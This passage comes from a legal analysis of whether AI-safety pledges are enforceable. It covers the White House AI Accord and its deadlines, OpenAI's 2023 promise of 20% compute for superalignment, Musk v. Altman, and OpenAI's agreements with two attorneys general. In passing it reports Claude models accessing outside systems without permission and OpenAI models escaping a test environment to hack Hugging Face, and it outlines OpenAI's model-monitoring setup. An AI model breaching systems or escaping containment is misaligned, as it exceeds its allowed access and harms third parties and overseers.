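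The controls are supposed to "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which looks like a promise of a result. If it is a guarantee, a single hack after the signing would break it, however careful the company had been. UNIDROIT's factors suggest a milder reading, because a party usually promises only to work for a result this uncertain. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, so its chief executive is unlikely to have guaranteed that this would never happen again. On the milder reading, a hack would be a reason to examine the controls, and the company would break its promise only if they were not "robust".

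"Robust" is the only word in the four layers that sets a minimum quality for the controls, and the text does not define it. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. A weak alarm would pass if it went off exactly when its designers meant it to. A judge would have to find the standard elsewhere, perhaps in the practice of the other five signatories or in what the company does to protect its own trade secrets.

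The Accord is closer to a contract than the 2023 commitments were. It has named parties and signatures, and a judge could read it as an exchange of promises among six competitors, each agreeing to pay for controls because the others would. A rival that had spent heavily on audits might have a measurable loss if another signatory saved money by ignoring them. It is harder to find anything the government gave in return. The duties fall on the companies, and the text leaves open whether Congress or an agency will later turn them into law. The government also could not easily claim that it gave up legislation in reliance on the pledges, since Trump opposed new federal AI rules anyway.

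Trump's own description of the Accord makes a contract still less likely. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump told reporters the Accord was "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Under section 21 of the Restatement, a shared intention to create only a moral duty could prevent a contract from forming. Trump was only one of seven signatories and spoke after the event, but the companies do not seem to have contradicted him.

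Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing the Accord. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but not the FTC. The FTC could still treat a false claim of compliance as deception. However, Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the agency's chairman helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October to handle AI policy. The official best placed to accuse a signatory of deceiving the public is therefore also working with the companies to carry out the Accord.

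### Dates agreed in December

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its chairman, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, was to run a working group on the Accord with the national cyber director. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the leaders' warning to AI companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action would not be tolerated. Neither the warning nor the Accord's four layers set a deadline.

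On 3 December officials met the six companies again and agreed on dates. Stan (2026) gives the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* and confirms that the September text had none.

| Step | Agreed date | Days after signing | What has no date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | 93 | When the team must have checked the controls |
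| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | 93 | When the auditor must finish an assessment |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | 93 | When the full controls must work, unless the roadmap gives a date |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 | 124 | When the company must go beyond the minimum |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 (an aim only) | 124 | When the company must fix what the committee finds |

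The dates make the simplest parts of the Accord easy to check. On 1 January 2027, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But a company could sign a contract with an auditor on New Year's Eve, have the auditor start in the summer, and still meet that deadline. The commitment to hold a board meeting is weaker still. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the end of January. This is a promise to try, so a company that made a serious attempt to hold the meeting could miss the date without breaking its promise.

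As of 6 December 2026 the pledges remained voluntary, and none of the dates had arrived.

The December meeting is closer to the American rule for sales of goods than to the notice in *Charles Rickards v Oppenheim*. The American rule encourages one side to propose a date and the other to accept it or object. Once both have agreed, a court no longer has to ask what would have been reasonable. In *Rickards*, Oppenheim gave his late car builders four weeks to finish, and the AI companies also had exactly four weeks, from 3 December, to appoint their teams and auditors. But Oppenheim imposed his date on builders who had already missed one, while the AI companies agreed to theirs and had no earlier date to miss.

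The consequences of missing a deadline also differ. Oppenheim could refuse the car and keep his money. If an AI company misses the 31 December deadline, the government has no payment to withhold and no contract to cancel, but it could criticise the company publicly or support the legislation it has so far opposed.

### Without the December dates

If the Accord had been a contract without agreed dates, a court would have had to set a reasonable time for each duty separately. The internal team should have come first, because a company can form one from its own staff without waiting for an outside supplier, and most large developers already employed people on model safety. A few weeks would probably have been enough, so 93 days looks generous.

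Hiring an outside auditor takes longer. The company and the auditor have to agree on access to secret models, confidentiality and the auditor's independence, and six companies were looking for similar expertise at the same time. Under *Hick v. Raymond and Reid*, a court would excuse delay caused by a real shortage of auditors if the company had started looking promptly, but not delay caused by the company's refusal to give any auditor useful access. Three months seems a fair estimate for a diligent company.

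Internal standards are harder to judge because the time they need depends on how demanding they are. A company could adopt a page of general principles in a day, while a tested system for detecting whether a model has reached the open internet might take many months. The December agreement addresses this by initially calling only for "minimum" standards. A court would look at the purpose of the promise, which was to stop models from breaking into other people's systems. The signatories were already training and running such models on the day they signed, so a company that put off all monitoring until the new year would have had trouble calling the delay reasonable, even if it was still writing its formal standards.

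The dates are some evidence of what was practical, since six companies accepted them with only four weeks to go. A judge would treat that evidence with care, because a company that had already chosen its auditor by 3 December gave up nothing by agreeing to have one by the end of the month. The date may therefore reflect how quickly the companies had moved, rather than how quickly a diligent company could have done the work.

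The six-month report that Wang and colleagues recommend would be a sensible first test of the duties that still have no date. Counted from the signing, it would be due on 29 March 2027, when an auditor hired in December would have had about three months to examine the controls. The Accord does not require such a report. Under its four layers, the auditors' findings go to a committee of each company's own board, and without further disclosure the public would have to rely on the company's account of them.

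## OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for alignment research

On 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the first White House commitments, OpenAI made a safety promise of its own that specified an amount and a period. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a research team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team would study how to make superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, follow human intent. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, which at an AI company comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs.

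OpenAI closed the team in May 2024. People familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20%, while OpenAI maintained that it was keeping its promise. No court appears to have considered the dispute, and the promise is probably not a contract, for much the same reasons as the White House pledges. Leike told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nobody had forced OpenAI to make the commitment. A recruit would have the best chance of enforcing it, because the announcement was also a job advertisement and someone may have given up a good job to join the team. Suppose such a recruit had a binding contract in the exact words OpenAI published.

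### An amount without a schedule

The promise is far more precise than anything in OpenAI's charter. It sets a share, 20%, and an end date, July 2027. The share applies to computing power "secured to date", which excludes anything OpenAI bought later. Leike told Wiblin that this covered all the computing power the company could then use and all it had placed purchase orders for.

That was a lot of computing power in 2023, but OpenAI has grown much larger since. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reports that the company expects to spend $50 billion on compute this year. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Warren put its spending commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years.

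OpenAI also set a goal of solving the core technical challenges within four years, but warned that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". Under UNIDROIT's distinction, that goal is at most a duty of effort, so OpenAI would not be in breach just because the research failed. The promise of compute looks more like a duty to achieve a specific result, since OpenAI decides how to use its own chips. If the research had received only 10% of the base by July 2027, OpenAI would be in breach however hard the researchers had worked.

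The promise doesn't specify how to count the 20%. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, Kahn (2024) quotes a source who said nobody ever told the team how to count it. The figure might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

Suppose the chips in the base could do 100 units of computing a year. The readings then give very different amounts, both in total and by mid-May 2024, about ten and a half months after the announcement.

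| Reading | Units by July 2027 | Units by mid-May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 80 | 17.5 |
| 5% in each of four years | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2% a year for three years, then 14% | 20 | 1.8 |
| Nothing for three years, then 20% | 20 | 0 |

The 80-unit reading treats compute as chips, a fifth of which OpenAI sets aside for the whole period. The other readings treat it as a single quantity of 20 units that OpenAI can use up over 48 months. At an even pace, OpenAI would deliver 4.4 units in the first ten and a half months, but it could deliver none by then, leave everything to the last year, and still keep its promise.

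The wording allows either total. Courts sometimes interpret an unresolved ambiguity against the party that chose the words, which would favour 80 units. OpenAI could reply that "over the next four years" naturally means one quantity spread over that period.

### What the team reportedly received

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it got far less than the promised share in OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused this team's requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source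 said the shortage of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on the social network X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work in the company.

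Kahn's sources, who spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, all said the team never got close to 20%. Leike's complaint, made under his own name, fits their account. Five sources said the problems grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and Altman returned within days, but another said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

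A more exact figure appeared in April 2026. According to Tech Brew, an investigation by The New Yorker found that the team had received around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If that means 1–2% of a year's computing on the 2023 chips, the team got 0.9–1.8 units before it closed, or 20–40% of what it would have received at an even pace towards 20 units.

The same figure looks the worst for OpenAI, but it also fits the slow start that Kahn's source described as one possible reading, with 1% or 2% a year until the fourth year. Such a schedule would keep the promise, but none of the reports mentions one, and a judge would want evidence that OpenAI had one at the time. The count also depends on the age of the hardware, because an old chip counts as much as a new one if the measure is chips, but much less if the measure is work done.

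### Is the object definite?

Judge Duffy refused to enforce the promise in *Pinnacle* because he had no clear guidelines for measuring effort. OpenAI supplied several. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as capable as a human at this work, and then use large amounts of compute to scale up its efforts. It listed methods such as using AI to help evaluate other AI, searching automatically for bad behaviour or signs of it inside a model, and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the tests caught them. In a footnote, it described success as including evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety community.

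A judge could classify many projects by this description. Research on how a weak model can supervise a strong one plainly counts, but a filter that stops ChatGPT from producing insults does not, because OpenAI wrote that the new work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models. Leike also told Wiblin that fixing jailbreaks (tricks that get round a chatbot's rules) and monitoring for abuse happened as part of the ChatGPT product. Some projects would fall in between. In Lord Justice Moore-Bick's terms, this makes the limits of the promise hard to state, but it does not make the promise too uncertain to bind.

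The promised compute could go to more than one team. Kahn treats it as a promise to Superalignment, but OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem and expected "many teams to contribute". Leike said much the same before any public dispute. He told Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team", since another group might scale up the team's methods and use much of the allocation. He told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that it would go to the team's effort "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

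This is good evidence for OpenAI, because Leike led the team and would have gained from the narrower reading. Proving that his team received 1–2% therefore doesn't prove that only 1–2% went to the problem. The recruit would have to count all the computing power OpenAI used for aligning superintelligence, including work by teams that Kahn's sources may have known little about.

### The comparator and the refused requests

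The promise gives a figure for the computing power, so a judge in July 2027 could decide whether OpenAI had delivered it and would not have to compare the company to anything. For the years before that, the question is whether OpenAI pursued the work with reasonable diligence, and a comparison would matter in answering it.

OpenAI's priority projects would be the obvious choice, as Velys was for J&J. The company had called the team its "chief basic research bet", so the recruit could ask how often OpenAI refused flex requests from the teams building its next product. She could also point out that OpenAI can reallocate chips when it wants to. According to ThePrint, it moved compute from Sora, its video app, to Codex, its coding agent, in March 2026.

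OpenAI could answer that, unlike J&J, it never promised to treat this work like its most important products. Leike told Wiblin that the commitment should be compared with the company's other spending on alignment rather than with its spending on making models more capable. But that comparison might not help OpenAI either, because Leike also said the commitment was far more than a threefold increase on what the company had been investing in alignment. If the records showed that alignment research had hardly grown in the first year, the recruit could use the project leader's own comparison against OpenAI.

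The refused requests might also help her shift the burden of proof to OpenAI, as Bloor did by proving Falstaff's indifference. A refusal alone is weak evidence, since chips were scarce and other teams were presumably refused too. Stronger evidence is the report from Kahn's source that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. A company that intends to deliver a fifth of a known quantity needs some way to tell whether it is on schedule, and without one OpenAI would have resembled Falstaff after it stopped setting sales goals.

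The evidence of indifference is still weaker than in *Bloor*. OpenAI gave the team two senior leaders, about 25 staff and enough compute to publish research. Falstaff's executives also testified under oath, whereas Kahn's sources were anonymous. A judge would probably want to see OpenAI's internal records before shifting the burden of proof. OpenAI would then have to show that it could not have provided significantly more compute without financial disaster, which would be difficult for a company launching new products at the time. But the outcome would probably depend on the quarterly budgets, whoever had to produce them.

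### Did closing the team repudiate the promise?

In May 2024, more than three of the four years remained. To sue then for the undelivered compute, the recruit would have needed to prove repudiation, a clear statement or act showing that a party will not perform. Repudiation can count as a breach before performance is due. The leading English case is *Hochster v. De La Tour* (1853). De La Tour had hired Hochster as a courier for a European tour starting on 1 June, then wrote in May that he had changed his mind. The court allowed Hochster to sue before June, so he did not have to keep himself available for the tour.

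OpenAI sent no such letter. Under the Restatement, a voluntary act can also be a repudiation if it leaves the promisor unable, or apparently unable, to perform. Closing the team doesn't easily meet that test, because OpenAI kept the chips and most of the researchers. If the promise was to use the compute for alignment research, whichever team did it, other teams could still fulfill it.

The recruit's best evidence from that month is the reply to Leike from Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Kahn reads their posts as emphasizing tests of models under development much more than theoretical work on making future models safe. That emphasis suggests that OpenAI might spend the compute on something else. The posts are not a clear refusal, though, because the two also wrote that safety work had to keep increasing to match the stakes of each new model.

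The arithmetic also favoured OpenAI in May 2024. If it had provided 1.8 of the 20 units, it could have provided the rest in the remaining 37 and a half months by working about 17% faster than an even pace. On the 80-unit reading, it would have had to work about 25% faster than an even pace to reach 80 units. But if the promise was 20% *each year*, the first year's share would have fallen due in July 2024, and catching up later would not have avoided a breach. OpenAI would have broken the promise then unless other teams had used nearly all of that share.

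A promisee who has good reason to doubt that the other side will perform can demand assurance. Under the Restatement, failure to give adequate assurance within a reasonable time can count as repudiation. Five senators made a similar request of OpenAI in a letter of 22 July (US Senate, 2024), although they were not promisees and had no contractual right to an answer. They asked OpenAI to tell them by 13 August whether it planned to honour the 20% commitment, what steps it was taking, and, if it did not plan to honour it, what percentage it was giving to safety research.

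NDTV (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied within ten days that the company would uphold the promise. He wrote that the promise had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. His answer on the 20% did not include the amount used so far or a schedule for the rest. The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

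Kwon's reply makes repudiation hard to argue. Even if closing the team was a repudiation, a promisor can usually withdraw one before the other side has relied on it or treated it as final. The reply may not have been an adequate assurance, though. When a customer asks a builder who is behind schedule for a plan, a bare promise to finish gives little assurance.

Kwon and Altman also described a different promise from the one OpenAI made in 2023. The compute was originally for aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI treated as separate from the safety of current products. "Safety efforts across the entire company" could include both. Altman also left out "secured to date", so a reader could think he meant a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, a much larger amount. A promisor can't change a contract by restating it, so a judge would use the July 2023 wording. Kwon and Altman were right that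 other teams' work could count, but only if it was work on aligning superintelligence.

Later remarks leave the same doubt. Tech Brew reports that when The New Yorker asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The recruit would quote both remarks, but the representative was confused and Altman was vague, so even together the remarks are not a clear refusal. Four months later, OpenAI also announced a large increase in safety work.

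### The safety spending of August 2026

That increase came after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes the response. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold, isolated risky work from the internet and expanded the automated monitoring of its models. It estimated that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored", which is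 the computing power used to run the models.

This 20% has a different base from the 20% promised in 2023. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as an extra burden on aspects of training, and *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as an addition to the compute used by whatever the system covers. Neither figure is a fifth of OpenAI's total compute.

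Monitoring could still use up the promised amount quickly. Suppose OpenAI's chips now do 1,000 units of computing a year, ten times the 2023 base, and monitoring 100 of those units takes 20 units a year. That would be only 2% of the company's current compute, but it would equal the entire four-year promise on the 20-unit reading. OpenAI's growth makes it easy to supply the promised amount late, so the main question is whether monitoring is the kind of work the promise covered.

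One reason not to count the monitoring system toward the 2023 promise is that OpenAI's post lists monitoring, alignment and security as separate safeguards. The system also watches models that OpenAI is building now, and in 2023 the company excluded the safety of current models from the promise. But the system's methods overlap with the 2023 plan. Its detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. In 2023 OpenAI proposed using AI to evaluate other AI and searching automatically for problems inside models, and it expected teams to scale methods "up to deployment".

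The boundary between current and future models has also moved. According to ThePrint, OpenAI says that Astra can already do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which is close to the automated researcher that Leike's team wanted to build. A judge would probably count the compute OpenAI used to develop and test the monitoring methods toward the promise. The compute used to run the finished system every day is harder to include, because OpenAI promised compute for *solving* a problem and monitoring mainly contains it.

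The training pause is weaker evidence of performance, because OpenAI still has to use the chips it frees for alignment research. The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control* reports that Altman told TIME the slowdown had moved a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment research and monitoring. The TIME article, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), also describes a shift of resources towards safety. The alignment part of that shift is the clearest evidence of performance since 2023, but neither article gives an amount or separates alignment research from monitoring.

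OpenAI wrote that its security work had involved "great cost", but it had promised compute, so money and engineers' time don't count. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute to investigate the hack, which is at most 0.03% of its expected compute spending for the year. Forlini adds that the Preparedness Framework already committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. The pause therefore kept a different promise, which doesn't normally discharge this one.

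Monitoring counts towards OpenAI's promise only if it was part of the promised work, not as a substitute for it. Courts sometimes forgive small departures from a contract, so OpenAI might argue that monitoring is close enough to what it promised. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a builder had fitted a country house with pipes of the same quality as those in the contract but a different make. Cardozo held that the owner still had to pay, because the mistake was innocent and trivial and replacing the pipes would have meant tearing out much of the finished house. He added that someone who departs from a contract deliberately can't expect the same leniency. OpenAI chose monitoring deliberately, and a system for catching misbehaviour is not interchangeable with research on preventing it.

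### Breach or compliance?

A lawyer for the recruit would start with the purpose of the promise. OpenAI offered the compute to help solve a problem within four years, and compute that arrives in the last few months would help little. When a sales contract leaves details of performance to one party, section 2-311 of the Uniform Commercial Code requires that party to choose them in good faith and within commercially reasonable limits. By analogy, OpenAI could choose its pace but could not leave the research badly short of compute while its own researchers were asking for more. J&J broke its efforts promise years before the last deadline, when it adopted a plan that it knew would delay the robot. The recruit would say that OpenAI did the same when it refused the requests and closed the team, leaving no known schedule for the remaining compute.

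OpenAI's lawyer would first argue that the four years have not ended, that the text contains no yearly minimum, and that the compute was for a problem that any team could work on. The lawyer would add that it was sensible to plan for heavy use towards the end. In 2023 Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale, and that the need for compute would be greatest once automated researchers could do the work. If Astra is such a researcher, that time may have arrived in 2026. OpenAI's promise also lacks the express duty of effort towards each milestone that J&J's contract contained.

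On the 20-unit reading, OpenAI has the better case for now. Even if it had provided nothing since May 2024, it could still deliver the remaining 18.2 units in the seven months from December 2026 to July 2027, at a little over six times the even pace. That would have strained OpenAI in 2023 but probably wouldn't now that the company is larger. The reports of refused requests suggest poor diligence in the first year, but they can't prove that OpenAI will miss a total that isn't yet due.

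If the promise meant 20% each year, the recruit has the better case. OpenAI would have been in breach since July 2024 unless teams outside Superalignment used more than nine-tenths of the share due by then. None of the published accounts suggests that they did.

The argument about pace ends in July 2027 on either reading. After that, OpenAI could answer the recruit by stating how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much it had since used on aligning superintelligence. It does not appear to have published either figure.

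## OpenAI's mission in Musk v. Altman and in its agreement with two attorneys general

Nobody has sued OpenAI over the 20% promise, but Elon Musk sued the company and its leaders over a much broader one in August 2024. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, accused them of abandoning the charity he said he had paid for. He lost on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had already obtained commitments from OpenAI about its mission and its safety decisions in October 2025, agreeing in return not to oppose its plan to restructure.

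### What Musk said OpenAI had promised

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that its founders later began to doubt that donations could pay for building AGI. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI "until you have made a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Sam Altman answered, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman said he would like to continue with it, and in January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

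In these replies, Altman expressed enthusiasm and Brockman a preference, which was not quite the firm commitment Musk had asked for. Brockman's January remark comes closest to a promise, but it is a promise of effort. If it had bound OpenAI, a court would have had to ask how hard the company tried to raise money as a charity before it set up a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019.

Besides these messages, Musk relied on two terms he said he had attached to his gifts: that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and that it would be open source, meaning it would share its technology publicly. He also relied on private notes from November 2017, in which Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if the company changed its form three months later "then it was a lie".

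OpenAI denied making any such promise. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that nobody ever promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this. In WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, an OpenAI lawyer says the money came with no conditions.

### From contract to charitable trust

The case began partly as a contract dispute. Midpage's *Musk v. Altman* (2025) summarises a May 2025 ruling in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's claim for breach of an express contract, which he based on several years of emails. She also dismissed his claim under the implied covenant of good faith but allowed him to redraft it, and she let him continue with a claim that the parties' conduct had created a contract. That October she made him choose between this last claim and one for unjust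 enrichment, which lets a court take back a benefit that the defendant has unfairly kept. Musk chose unjust enrichment, so no jury considered whether OpenAI had broken a contract.

By late April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), two claims against OpenAI remained: unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, faced a claim of helping with the breach.

A charitable trust exists when someone hands over property and shows an intention that the recipient use it for a charitable purpose. The donor does not need to receive anything in exchange, so a lack of consideration is not a problem. But the purpose has to be specific. Gonzalez Rogers explained that a gift to a hospital for medical research can create a trust, while a gift for a charity's general purposes does not. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached his two terms to his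 donations.

Gonzalez Rogers also rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor can't sue to enforce a charitable trust. California once let only its attorney general bring such suits, but in *Holt* (1964) the state's supreme court also allowed them from people with a special interest in the trust, and she held that a donor has one. The *Holt* court still wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public, so someone who had merely read OpenAI's charter would have little basis to sue under this law.

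### A verdict on timing alone

After a three-week trial, the nine advisory jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the first question on the verdict form was whether he had sued in time, and that the jurors stopped there. Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who had the final decision, adopted their answer and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

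According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the limitation period. Nobody therefore decided whether OpenAI had made the promise or broken it. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, went further than the verdict when he said outside the courthouse that the jurors had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts".

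Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. Under California's discovery rule, each period began when he learned of the wrong or had reason to. Because he filed in August 2024, he had to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the breach of trust before August 2021. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he learned the extent of the change only in 2023, while OpenAI pointed to events years earlier.

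| When Musk might have sued | What had happened | What OpenAI could have answered at the time | Was a suit in August 2024 soon enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | Musk suspected he was "being swindled" | It was still a nonprofit, and its leaders had said they supported that | No |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary | The subsidiary capped investors' profits and put the mission first | No |
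| September 2020 | Microsoft licensed GPT-3 exclusively, and Musk wrote that it had "essentially captured" OpenAI | One licence did not end the charity's mission | No |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion | The nonprofit still existed and still had its mission | Yes |

### Too early or too late

OpenAI could have answered Musk's claims best in the early years, when he still had time to sue. In 2017 he had only a suspicion and some friendly emails. By 2023 he could point to a company with billions of dollars from investors, but OpenAI could ask why he had not acted on what he wrote in 2020. The gallery that waited 13 years for Annie Leibovitz's photograph had a similar problem, although its contract called for a single delivery. The date of a breach is harder to identify when the promise is to *remain* something, because the promisor can move away from it in steps,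 none of which is clearly the breach.

Musk also failed when he asked the court in late 2024 to block OpenAI's planned conversion to a for-profit company. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because it was "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed at all, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports. She did not say that his request came too early, and she offered him a faster trial. But courts rarely block a company's plans because of a promise that may not exist, and Musk had not yet had the chance to prove at trial that his did.

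The discovery rule only partly resolves the dilemma, because it protects a promisee who had no way of knowing of the breach but works against one who watches closely and complains in public. There is also a case for suing early despite weak evidence. Musk obtained Brockman's notes only because the lawsuit forced OpenAI to hand them over, and a suit filed in 2019 might have produced them in time to use them. But that suit would first have had to survive a motion to dismiss with little more than the emails.

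A critic of a safety research pledge would face the same difficulty, if the pledge were binding. Suppose a developer cuts its safety staff by a tenth every year. The first cut looks like ordinary management. After six years almost half the staff has gone, but a court might hold that the critic should have sued over the first or second cut. Some courts treat each failure to perform a continuing duty as a new breach with its own limitation period, so the critic could still sue over the most recent years. Musk's complaint was harder to divide into separate breaches because he objected to a change in what OpenAI was.

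Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his post: "The only question is WHEN they did it!" The jury had just decided that question against him. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

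### What the attorneys general obtained

In 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can earn unlimited profits but has a public purpose written into its charter. It needed the two attorneys general not to oppose this, because both supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop it.

Of all OpenAI's public safety undertakings, those in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, look most like a contract. The memorandum has most of what the White House pledges lacked. It names a promisor, the OpenAI nonprofit, and a promisee, Attorney General Rob Bonta acting for the people of California. OpenAI accepts a list of terms, and Bonta "shall not object" to the restructuring. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's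 written consent. The words "It is therefore agreed" introduce the terms, though OpenAI could point out that the document calls them "Representations".

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection on similar conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists eight of them and explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". OpenAI addressed its charter to everybody, which left no obvious person to enforce it, but Delaware law gives that job to the attorney general.

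Neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's list sets a fine for breaking the terms, or a payment like the $1.1 million a year that Falstaff would have owed for dropping Ballantine. A court could order OpenAI to perform, and Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to. Bonta conditioned his decision not to object on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, and he reserved all his other powers. But the restructuring has already happened, and it would be very hard to undo after investors have bought shares in the new company.

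### Dated duties and undated ones

Several of the California terms specify a time. Within a year, at least one director in addition to the chair of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.

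OpenAI met the one-year limit on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks early, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board. Delaware's version of the agreement requires two directors who are not on the company's board. A judge would probably read California's version the same way, since the aim was independent oversight, although it calls for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board and a very literal reading could exclude a newcomer. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page published a year after the deal, objects that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. That is a criticism of the agreement's terms rather than of OpenAI's compliance, because the attorneys general asked for one more separate director and OpenAI appointed one.

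The deadline for the annual report is a little less certain. If the year runs from the restructuring, the first report was due in late October 2026. If "annually" means once in each calendar year, OpenAI could argue for a deadline at the end of December. The two dates are only about two months apart.

The terms closest to safety work have no date. The committee has authority to halt the release of a model, and a contract must give it an effective right to approve the company's safety decisions. OpenAI must send that contract to the attorney general "promptly", which a court would probably interpret as within a reasonable time. OpenAI also "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The text doesn't specify which measures or how many, but because OpenAI must "continue" them, a court could compare its current measures with those of October 2025, much as Lord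 Justice Longmore used the airport's past conduct in *Jet2*.

The memorandum contains no best-efforts clause for OpenAI. Only the attorney general promises to "endeavor" to do something, which is to avoid duplicating work when reviewing a transaction. OpenAI's obligations usually use the word "reasonable". The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support that the nonprofit "reasonably requires" for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

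This avoids the problem that defeated Pinnacle Books, because the court can ask whether the board requested something and whether the company supplied it, without needing its own measure of effort. The weakness is that the two boards have mostly the same members. If the nonprofit never asks for its own safety expert, the company has refused nothing, and any complaint would have to be that the nonprofit's directors neglected their duties.

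### The charter's new position

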